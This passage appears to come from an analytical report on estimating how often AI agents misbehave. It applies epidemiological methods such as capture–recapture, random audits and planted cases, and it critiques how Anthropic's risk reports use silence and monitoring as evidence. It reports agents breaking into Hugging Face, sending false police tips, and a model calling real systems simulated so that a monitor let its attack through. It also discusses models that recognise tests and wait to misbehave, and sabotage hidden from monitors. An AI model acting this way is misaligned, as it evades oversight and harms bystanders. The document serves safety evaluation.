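The reported cases were more severe than the unreported ones, and staff seldom reported damage from diuretics. Rolland and colleagues attribute the low reporting for diuretics to doctors' familiarity with the damage. Familiarity with a type of agent misbehavior could likewise reduce complaints about it.

### How the estimate fails

The formula can give a badly wrong estimate when one list influences the other. Suppose that 5 of the 10 overlapping cases in the invented example entered the developer's list only because outsiders had publicised them. Without those 5, the log review would have found 45 cases, and 5 would be on both lists. The estimated total becomes 20 × 45 / 5 = 180. Since the two lists still contain 60 different cases, the estimated number of cases on neither list rises from 40 to 120.

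The estimate can also be too high. If outside researchers published only cases that a developer had not already disclosed, the overlap between the two lists would be too small. With only two lists, analysts can't test whether the lists are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three sources.

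Another problem arises when some acts are much easier to find than others. The invented numbers below add up to the same 20, 50 and 10 as before.

| Kind of act | True number | Outside reports | Log review | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Data errors | 200 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | 20 | 50 | 10 |

The formula again gives 100, but the true number is 240. An analyst who treated the two kinds separately would get the right answer for break-ins, since 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. For data errors there is no overlap, so the formula gives no estimate. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* used separate estimates where the two sources covered different groups of people.

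The estimate leaves out acts that neither list could have included. If another 1,000 acts had left no log and no victim had noticed them, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100.

### Why the agent record of 2026 does not fit

The lists of agent misbehaviour from 2026 are not independent, since Anthropic's log review and the outside searches for agent traces both followed the Hugging Face disclosure. A third list based on those searches would therefore do little to solve the problem. At least one victim's report also depended on a developer, since the Philadelphia police announced the false tip only after Anthropic had told them about it.

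*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes a similar dependence in Norway. When the police and labour inspectors learn of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably hears about it from them and records it as work-related. This sharing of information makes the records more complete, but it also makes estimates of the number of unrecorded deaths too low.

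Analysts would also struggle to match cases across lists. A victim may not know which model was involved, and Anthropic has not named most of the organisations that its models affected, so analysts could miss that the same act is on both lists. Missed matches make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. The lists would also need a common unit, because the attack on Hugging Face could count as one case or as about 700. Since there are errors in both directions, we could not tell whether a capture–recapture estimate from these lists was too high or too low, so it would be worth very little.

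### Where agents differ from drugs

Because health systems count prescriptions, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* could divide reports by the number of people who had at least one outpatient prescription in a year. This measure of exposure is imperfect because it leaves out people who took only hospital or over-the-counter drugs and doesn't show whether patients took what their doctors prescribed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that for most AI harms, comparable figures don't exist or aren't public. Even a count of agent runs would not show how many strangers each run affected.

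Self-driving cars are an exception, because companies that test them in California must report collisions and the state has records of the miles driven. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to estimate the risk from deepfakes without such records. They used the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub as a stand-in for exposure and Google searches to adjust for publicity. They concluded that such models could not determine the risk, and proposed that expert panels make a rougher judgement, such as whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or established. Statistical adjustments are unlikely to replace proper counts of agent activity either.

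An agent can disguise its traffic, delete files or write like a human, whereas a drug does nothing to conceal its effects. The chance of detecting a given drug reaction may change as doctors learn about it. For agents, the chance of detection could also change between models, because a more capable agent might leave fewer signs than its predecessor. A detection probability measured on one model could therefore be too high for the next.

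Patients also usually know which drug they took and can check the package, while bystanders have no package to check when an agent misbehaves. Even with this information, some Eltroxin patients had extensive medical tests before anyone suspected a tablet they had taken for years, according to Medsafe's analysis.

### Random audits and planted cases

Random audits carry over well from medicine because they remove the need to assume independence. If reviewers choose runs at random, publicity can't affect which ones they examine. Doerfler and colleagues call such a sample an "anchor stream" and show that the other list then need not be representative at all. Their example combines reports of recurrent breast cancer with a staff review of the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients.

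The simplest estimate of the total divides the number of new cases found in an audit by the fraction of runs audited, then adds the cases outsiders have already reported. Suppose outsiders have reported 20 harmful acts among a developer's million runs. Reviewers audit a random 10% of the runs and find 30 acts that nobody had reported. The estimate is 20 + 30 / 0.1 = 320, with a 95% interval of roughly 220 to 420. A 1% audit that found 3 such acts would give the same estimate, but the interval would run from about 80 to 900, so audits for rare harms have to be large.

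The reviewers also need their own definition of harm. *Hospital Identification of Patient Harm Events* (2023), a plan by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), set out to check whether hospitals had recorded harm that medical reviewers had already identified. According to TechTarget, the hospitals' systems had missed 49% of the harm from October 2018, compared with 86% in a 2012 report. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, staff often said they had not considered a missed event to be harm. A developer's staff might similarly dismiss an unwanted email or a junk web form, so an outside auditor would probably get a more complete count.

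An audit can still miss harmful acts in the runs it covers if reviewers fail to recognise them. Auditors can measure how often this happens by planting known cases. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) tests a method for finding animal collisions that police recorded as something else. The number of such errors in real crash data is unknown, so the researchers deliberately relabelled 25%, 50% or 75% of the confirmed animal collisions and checked how many the method recovered.

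A developer could do the same by adding transcripts of known harmful acts to its logs without telling the reviewers. Suppose it plants 50 break-ins and 50 data errors, and the reviewers find 40 of the break-ins and 10 of the data errors. Their detection probabilities are then 80% and 20%. If they also find 8 real cases of each kind, the logs probably contain about 10 real break-ins and 40 real data errors. This would be a much stronger test than Anthropic's rediscovery of its four known incidents. However, if the planted cases are more obvious than real ones, the reviewers will seem better than they are. The developer also can't plant kinds of misbehaviour that it hasn't thought of, so the test can't measure how often reviewers detect them.

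Planted cases could also show how often bystanders notice and report agents, but researchers can't ethically send false police tips or break into companies. They could instead recruit people and organisations who agree to receive harmless agent messages or altered records at unannounced times over several months. Volunteers would be more alert than most people because they expect a test, so the share of planted cases they reported would probably be an upper limit for everyone else.

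## Base rates from outside reports in safety cases

Developers already cite records of ordinary use when they argue that a model is safe, but they lack measurements of how likely misbehavior is to be detected, which random audits and planted cases could provide. The clearest examples are Anthropic's safety cases, which deal mainly with sabotage. In sabotage, a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely.

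### How safety cases use the record

In its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 partly by looking at Claude Sonnet 3.7 and other earlier models. Many people had used those models, and Anthropic had seen no major, safety-relevant change in their behaviour between testing and real use, based on its own monitoring and informal reports from users. Where it did no monitoring, it expected to hear about "a significant fraction of highly-consequential incidents" from affected users.

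That phrase is a detection probability in words, and it could mean 20% or 80%. It also covers users, who are not bystanders. Anthropic lists email, social media and the thumbs-down button in its apps as ways people outside the company report strange behaviour. A bystander has no thumbs-down button and may not know that an agent was involved, let alone that it was running Claude.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) makes the argument more explicitly. Anthropic writes that if any earlier model had been consistently pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals its developer would reject, "we would likely expect to have seen warning signs". The record again combines monitoring with user reports, and Anthropic adds that many outside researchers study Claude models and look for such signs.

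Anthropic says the argument works only if the new model resembles an earlier one in training and is not dramatically more capable, so it cannot show in advance that all future models will be safe. Anthropic also notes that a misaligned model might decide it could not risk getting caught, and then do nothing or act only in ways that would stay unnoticed for months. It thinks it very unlikely that current models could reach that point without earlier failures that gave some warning.

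One claim in the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* begins "Experience with prior Anthropic models suggests that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely". Misalignment is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of situations. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the reasoning, which is that Anthropic trained its earlier models in similar ways, would have detected severe and pervasive misalignment in them, and detected none. The assumption that Anthropic would have detected it depends on a separate claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. On this reading, the record consists mainly of what Anthropic's own monitoring would have caught, and complaints matter less than in the two earlier reports.

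No other developer seems to have published an equally explicit argument. The nearest parallel is from an evaluator, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That presumably means no major incidents had become public, not that customers' logs contained none.

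### The upper bound when nobody reports anything

Suppose people run a model n times, it commits a certain harmful act at a base rate of r per run, and each act has a detection probability of d. The expected number of reports is then n × r × d. If the acts are rare and independent, the chance of receiving no reports at all is e^(−nrd). This chance falls to 5% when nrd is about 3, which gives a 95% upper bound:

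r ≤ 3 / (nd), approximately

If a million runs produce no outside reports, the 95% upper bound on the rate of misbehavior is 3 acts per million runs if every act is reported (d = 1) and 300 per million if one in a hundred is (d = 0.01). Any higher rate would have produced at least one report more than 95% of the time. A developer that assumed every act is reported, when only one in a hundred is, would understate the bound by a factor of 100.

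If nothing is known about d, there is no useful bound, because d could be so small that even a very common behaviour would produce no reports. But a developer only needs a lower limit on d. If it can show that d is at least 0.05, it can put 0.05 into the formula and get a valid bound of 60 per million.

The formula also needs a value for n. In both the pilot report and the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic describes its earlier models as deployed "extremely widely", which is surely true but doesn't provide that value. Even an exact total of runs could mislead, because most runs give a model no opportunity for the act in question. A model suggesting recipes, for example, cannot plant a flaw in a company's software. If only one run in a hundred offers an opportunity, the upper bound per opportunity is 100 times the bound per run.

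Harmful acts often aren't independent either. In the AI Village, one agent's false claim about the charity Heifer spread to the others, and about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose acts come in clusters of 50, and outsiders discover either a whole cluster or none of it. The formula then limits the number of clusters, so the upper bound on acts is 50 times as high. Even with d = 1, a million runs with no outside reports would be compatible with 150 acts.

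### How much silence should change a belief

An upper bound shows which rates a lack of reports rules out. A reader of a safety case who already suspects a certain fault may instead want to know how much that lack of reports should reduce the suspicion.

A model suspected of misbehaving once in 100,000 runs would commit about ten such acts over a million runs. If the suspicion is right and each act has probability d of being reported, the chance of no reports is e^(−10d). If the model never misbehaves this way, that chance is 1, leaving aside false reports. The ratio of the second chance to the first, e^(10d), measures how strongly the absence of reports favours the view that the model has no such behaviour.

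| Detection probability | Chance of silence if the suspicion is right | Silence favours "no such behaviour" by | A 50% suspicion falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 148 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 2.7 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 1.1 to 1 | 48% |

With d = 0.5, silence nearly settles the matter. With d = 0.01, it should leave a reader almost as worried as before.

Uncertainty about d weakens the evidence further, and using an average value hides this. Suppose d is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.01. With the average, 0.255, silence would favour "no such behaviour" by about 13 to 1. But the correct calculation averages the chances of silence under the two values, 0.7% and 90%, and gives only 2.2 to 1. Most of the remaining suspicion comes from the possibility that the acts are hard to detect.

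More runs cannot solve this problem if the behaviour might be undetectable. If there is a 10% chance that it is (that d is effectively zero), then silence is at least 10% likely even when the suspicion is right, so silence can never favour "no such behaviour" by more than 10 to 1. Once the record is long enough to reach that limit, further silent runs add no evidence.

Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is meant to show that this possibility is unlikely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the resulting argument as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". That reasoning is correct whenever d is above zero, but the strength of the conclusion depends on how well Anthropic can support its claim. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that much of the support comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise and manipulate.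 He also asks whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since it learned of the July break-ins only by going back through old records. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

Still, a lack of reports is strong evidence against a fault that would appear often. Suppose a misaligned model acted on its goals once in 1,000 runs, and people ran it 100 million times. It would commit 100,000 harmful acts, and even if each had only a 0.0001 probability of detection, we would expect ten reports. Receiving none would then favour "no such behaviour" by about 22,000 to 1. thezvi, who is sceptical of many of the arguments, agrees that people would probably have noticed pervasive misalignment.

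The same reasoning is much weaker for what Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in a narrow set of situations. The acts would be rarer, and the situations may be the ones where detection is least likely. As thezvi points out, the trigger could be the model's confidence that it is not in training or being tested. Anthropic is also less confident about this kind of misalignment than about the pervasive kind.

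### Why one detection probability is not enough

The first two rows below use the detection probabilities for public insults and silent data errors from the invented example at the beginning. The third uses another invented probability, for sabotage that takes effect long after the act. Each row assumes a million runs and no reports.

| Kind of act | d | 95% upper bound | Silence favours "no such behaviour" at a suspected rate of 1 in 100,000 by |
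|---|---|---|---|
| Public insult | 0.36 | 8 per million runs | 37 to 1 |
| Silent data error | 0.0005 | 6,000 per million runs | 1.005 to 1 |
| Delayed sabotage | 0.00001 | 300,000 per million runs | 1.0001 to 1 |

The same lack of complaints that almost rules out frequent insults would be compatible with sabotage in 30% of runs. Nobody believes that current models commit sabotage that often, but that judgment has to rest on other evidence.

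Anthropic's 2026 reports consider eight routes by which a model's actions could lead to catastrophe. In most of them, the model acts inside the developer. It might hold back effort on safety research, plant a flaw in code for a later model to exploit, or corrupt the data used to train its successors. A bystander could notice nothing until the damage spread beyond the company, and by then it would be very hard to trace. Only the last two routes, which concern other AI developers and governments, take place mainly in outside organisations.

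Delay lowers d even for acts that are eventually discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders discover 40% of hidden software flaws within two years but only 2% within three months. A safety case written three months after a model's release should use 2%. METR's reassurance about Opus 4.6 relied on weeks of public use, which is long enough for a public attack on a stranger to become known but not for most hidden software flaws.

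According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic responds to the problem of low detection in the August report by arguing that a model trying to cause catastrophic harm would probably have to make several attempts, that many of these would occur where Anthropic monitors, and that it would catch at least one. Repeated attempts can make detection much more likely. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the chances are independent, it will catch at least one of 50 attempts 99.5% of the time.

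The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a monitor that does not recognise one attempt as harmful may not recognise the next 49 either. When Anthropic later tested a monitor on the case of Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, for example, the monitor kept accepting the model's claim that its environment was a simulation. thezvi similarly worries that dangerous behaviour might not look very different from the milder misbehaviour that developers already see and tolerate.

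Conversely, minor but conspicuous misconduct can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose model A insults somebody in public once in 10,000 runs, while model B silently corrupts data once in 1,000. Over a million runs each, model A commits 100 harmful acts and model B commits 1,000. With the detection probabilities in the table, people would file about 36 complaints about model A and most likely none about model B, so a customer who chose the model with fewer complaints would choose the one that does more harm.

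Even for the same kind of act, complaints can be used to compare two models only if the models have equal exposure and equal detection probabilities, or if the comparison corrects for the differences. Suppose outsiders make 30 complaints about unwanted emails from one model and ten about another. If the first model handled twice as many runs, and each of its emails was 1.5 times as likely to lead to a complaint, the base rates are the same. Its emails could be more likely to lead to complaints simply because its operators have it sign them with its name, as the AI Village agent did when it wrote to Rob Pike.

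### What a single report can refute

A verified outside report proves that a behaviour exists. If a developer claims that its agents never contact strangers without permission, one unauthorised email traced to one of those agents refutes the claim, even if millions of other runs went well. A lack of reports doesn't prove the claim, so outside reports are much more useful for refuting safety claims than for supporting them.

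Reports also put a lower limit on the base rate without any estimate of d. Suppose outsiders make 20 genuine, independent reports over a million runs. If every act was reported, the 95% lower bound on the rate is 13 per million. Any unreported acts would make the rate higher. A developer that claimed a rate of one per million would have to explain why the reports were false, or why they all had the same cause.

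Outside reports don't depend on the developer's honesty, competence or choice of what to measure. A harmed programmer can write a blog post about a case even if the developer leaves it out of a system card. This independence is incomplete, because outsiders often need the developer to confirm which model was involved. For example, Hugging Face proved on its own that an agent had broken in, but not that the agent was OpenAI's.

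Incidents have already changed at least one safety judgement. In a document for the release of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Most of those disclosures came from log reviews, but Anthropic began its own review because of the intrusion that Hugging Face had detected, so an outside discovery contributed indirectly. In November, thezvi tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that "low" was still the right rating for Anthropic's next model.

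A report can refute a safety claim only if the claim is specific enough. METR criticised Anthropic for never saying, even roughly, how often misaligned behaviour would have to occur, or what kind it would have to be, to count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, a developer can describe each new incident as regrettable but consistent with its conclusion. The pilot report does contain one clear test. Further investigation would be needed if a model that had passed an alignment audit attempted an unexpected and egregious act that could substantially raise the risk of sabotage. That threshold is so high that few complaints from bystanders would reach it.

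### Rates from a developer's own monitoring

Instead of waiting for complaints, a developer can calculate rates from its own logs, as some system cards do. The developer knows the exposure and the model, and can estimate d by testing its monitor on known examples of misbehaviour. Logs also contain acts that users miss. Of the 44 incidents on METR's list, five involved steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

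Anthropic's internal monitoring, described in the Opus 4.6 report, shows how such an estimate could work. For more than 90% of employees, a supervising model checked at least 10% of Claude Code's code edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, a summarising tool condensed the rest, and a researcher read the summaries along with about 20 full transcripts a week. Nobody found an act that would significantly contribute to any of the eight routes to catastrophe.

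Anthropic tested the supervisor on four sets of examples:

| Test cases | Number | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of subtle attacks | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks supplied by outside researchers | 46 | 98% |
| Real transcripts edited to include harmful acts | 5 | 100% |

These results cover only one step. If the supervisor checks 10% of commands and catches 91% of the harmful ones it checks, d is about 9% for a single-command act. It would be higher for an act spread over several commands, because the supervisor also reads the earlier steps of the run. Over a million commands, finding nothing would give an upper bound of about 33 harmful acts per million if the later steps discarded no true alarms, and 66 per million if they discarded half. Anthropic did not test the false-alarm filter in the same way,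 so the right figure is unknown. This is still a far better basis for a bound than "a significant fraction".

The test cases are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The most realistic set contains only five transcripts, and a supervisor that catches just 55% of such cases would still catch all five one time in 20. Older and weaker models wrote some of the other attacks, and those attacks may be easier to spot than anything Opus 4.6 would attempt. Good results on artificial attacks also don't guarantee success on a real one. The monitor that Anthropic later tried on the Mythos 5 incident used a newer model than this supervisor but would probably have missed the case.

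An alert is also useless if people dismiss it. In its August 31 account of its safety work, Anthropic describes reviewers who rejected correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so some of those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Tests of one part of a system can also be mistaken for tests of the whole. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of the monitoring system. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), outside testers have found gaps in a developer's monitoring too.

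A rate measured by monitoring also applies only where the developer monitors. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, but acknowledges in the Opus 4.6 report that it knows less about how other organisations use its models. It notes in the pilot report that customers can connect Claude to any tools they like and may not tell Anthropic what those tools can do. A search also covers only the records that someone remembers to include, as the missed set of transcripts in July showed.

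Monitored rates are therefore better evidence for a safety case, if the developer tests every step of the monitoring and publishes the results. Complaints are still a useful check, because if bystanders report several acts of a kind that, judging from the logs, almost never happens, the estimate of d is probably wrong.

Comparing companies would require an outsider to apply the same definitions to each company's logs. This is plausible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from agents working inside each company during the same month.

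### Whether a record carries over to a new model

Most safety cases appear around a model's release, when there are few or no outside reports about it. The developer has to estimate the base rate from reports about an earlier model, but the new model may differ in both how likely it is to misbehave and how well it hides what it does.

The conclusions of Anthropic's pilot report no longer apply automatically to a new model if, for example, it goes through at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one, or improves by as much as a fivefold increase in computing power would allow. Anthropic judged that the report covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, although all three came out within months of Opus 4. Because small amounts of additional training can change a model's behaviour, Anthropic expected nearly every new model to need at least a partial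 new audit.

Anthropic considered the previous model, Opus 4.5, similar enough to Opus 4.6 to be informative. METR disagreed. After seeing confidential details of the training and running its own tests, it thought the changes might be too large for Opus 4.5's behavior to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. The jump from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview was even larger. thezvi compares it to several normal releases, and Anthropic also let Mythos Preview work more autonomously than any earlier model.

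An earlier model's record can only partly reduce suspicion of a new model if the two may differ in relevant ways. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has some fault, and a 30% chance that its training has made the old record irrelevant. Even if the old record proved that the earlier model did not have the fault, the reviewer's 10% estimate would fall only to about 3%. To lower it further, the developer needs evidence about the new model itself.

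Greater capability can also reduce d without producing any reports, because a more capable model may hide its misbehavior better. If d falls to a tenth of its value for the previous model, the same number of runs without a report supports an upper bound on the misbehavior rate that is ten times as high. A developer that kept using the old value of d could not tell whether the new model misbehaved less or hid its misbehavior better.

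### Whether it carries over to internal use

Customers ask a model for spreadsheets, essays and apps, while a developer's own staff may let it change training code or run safety experiments. A good record with customers is weak evidence of how the model would behave with that kind of access. Anthropic claims in its August report that catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use. If that is right, outside complaints come mostly from the setting that matters less for this safety case.

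Some models have no public record. The August report covers "Model 2", an internal model that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic did not plan to release. Hardly any outsider could have complained about it, so the lack of complaints is no evidence about its behaviour. Agents running it internally might still harm a bystander, as agents did during the July tests, but the victim would be even less likely to identify an unreleased model than a familiar one.

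Employees are probably also more likely to detect sabotage in a model's first week of use than in its third month, when they trust the model and approve its commands without reading them closely. Anthropic expected ordinary use by employees to be one of the main ways of detecting attempted sabotage, and observed that they use a new model more cautiously in the first few days and are especially inclined to report problems then. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic notes that most users automatically approve code changes and simple commands, and that human review of other commands seems weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant.

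### Models that suspect a test

Records from real use have one clear advantage over tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Anthropic argues that if developers' training tended to produce such models, behaviour would differ between testing and at least some real use, and it says it has not seen a major difference. This argument would be persuasive if such models misbehaved openly as soon as they were in real use.

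The argument is less persuasive for a model that waits for a good opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic accepts in the pilot report that the argument would fail if its models had dangerous goals but did not yet believe they were in a situation where it made sense to act on them. It thought such waiting would require implausibly strong awareness and reasoning from the models of the time. In Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4, the model showed clear signs of suspecting an artificial situation in about 5% of conversations. In the later Siren tests, the newest models raised that possibility in 43% to 67% of scenarios. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the assumption that models lack this awareness is now harder to defend.

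Developers can also make the opposite mistake of relying too heavily on a long record of good behaviour with ordinary customers. Those customers rarely give a model any reason to suspect a test, so the record is weak evidence about what the model will do when a real system looks artificial. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. A developer would need to count such situations separately, because they may make up a tiny share of the runs and a large share of the serious harm.

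### What a safety case should state

When a safety case cites a field record, it should give the exposure, the route of discovery, an estimate of d for each kind of act, and the evidence for that estimate. The exposure should include the dates, the models, the kinds of task, and the number of runs in which the act was possible. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, requested much of this information about the July review. The office asked what period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones.

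The invented example below shows what a usable statement could look like for a model with no known incidents.

| Kind of act | Exposure | Route of discovery | Estimated d | Evidence for d | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public attack on a stranger | 2 million runs that could post online | Outside complaints | 0.2 | Survey of people who had rejected agents' work | 7.5 per million |
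| Break-in | 2 million runs with network access | Log review | 0.8 | Reviewers found 40 of 50 planted cases | 1.9 per million |
| Delayed sabotage | 500,000 internal coding runs | Log review | Unknown | None | None |

A cautious developer would use the low end of each estimate. Finding 40 of 50 planted break-ins is compatible with a detection probability as low as about 67%, which raises the second bound to 2.2 per million. The developer should also say how long after the acts it stopped counting reports, since a complaint that takes a year to arrive is missed if counting stops after three months.

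Outsiders need to be able to check the evidence for d. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the text of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a report's text alone cannot show whether a monitor would have caught the acts it is supposed to catch. To judge that, a reviewer would have to see the planted cases, the alerts and how staff responded to them.

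For delayed sabotage, the last row currently applies. A developer can still argue that its model is safe in this respect, but it has to rely on other evidence, such as tests of how well the model can hide its actions, and on security measures that would limit the damage if the model attempted sabotage.
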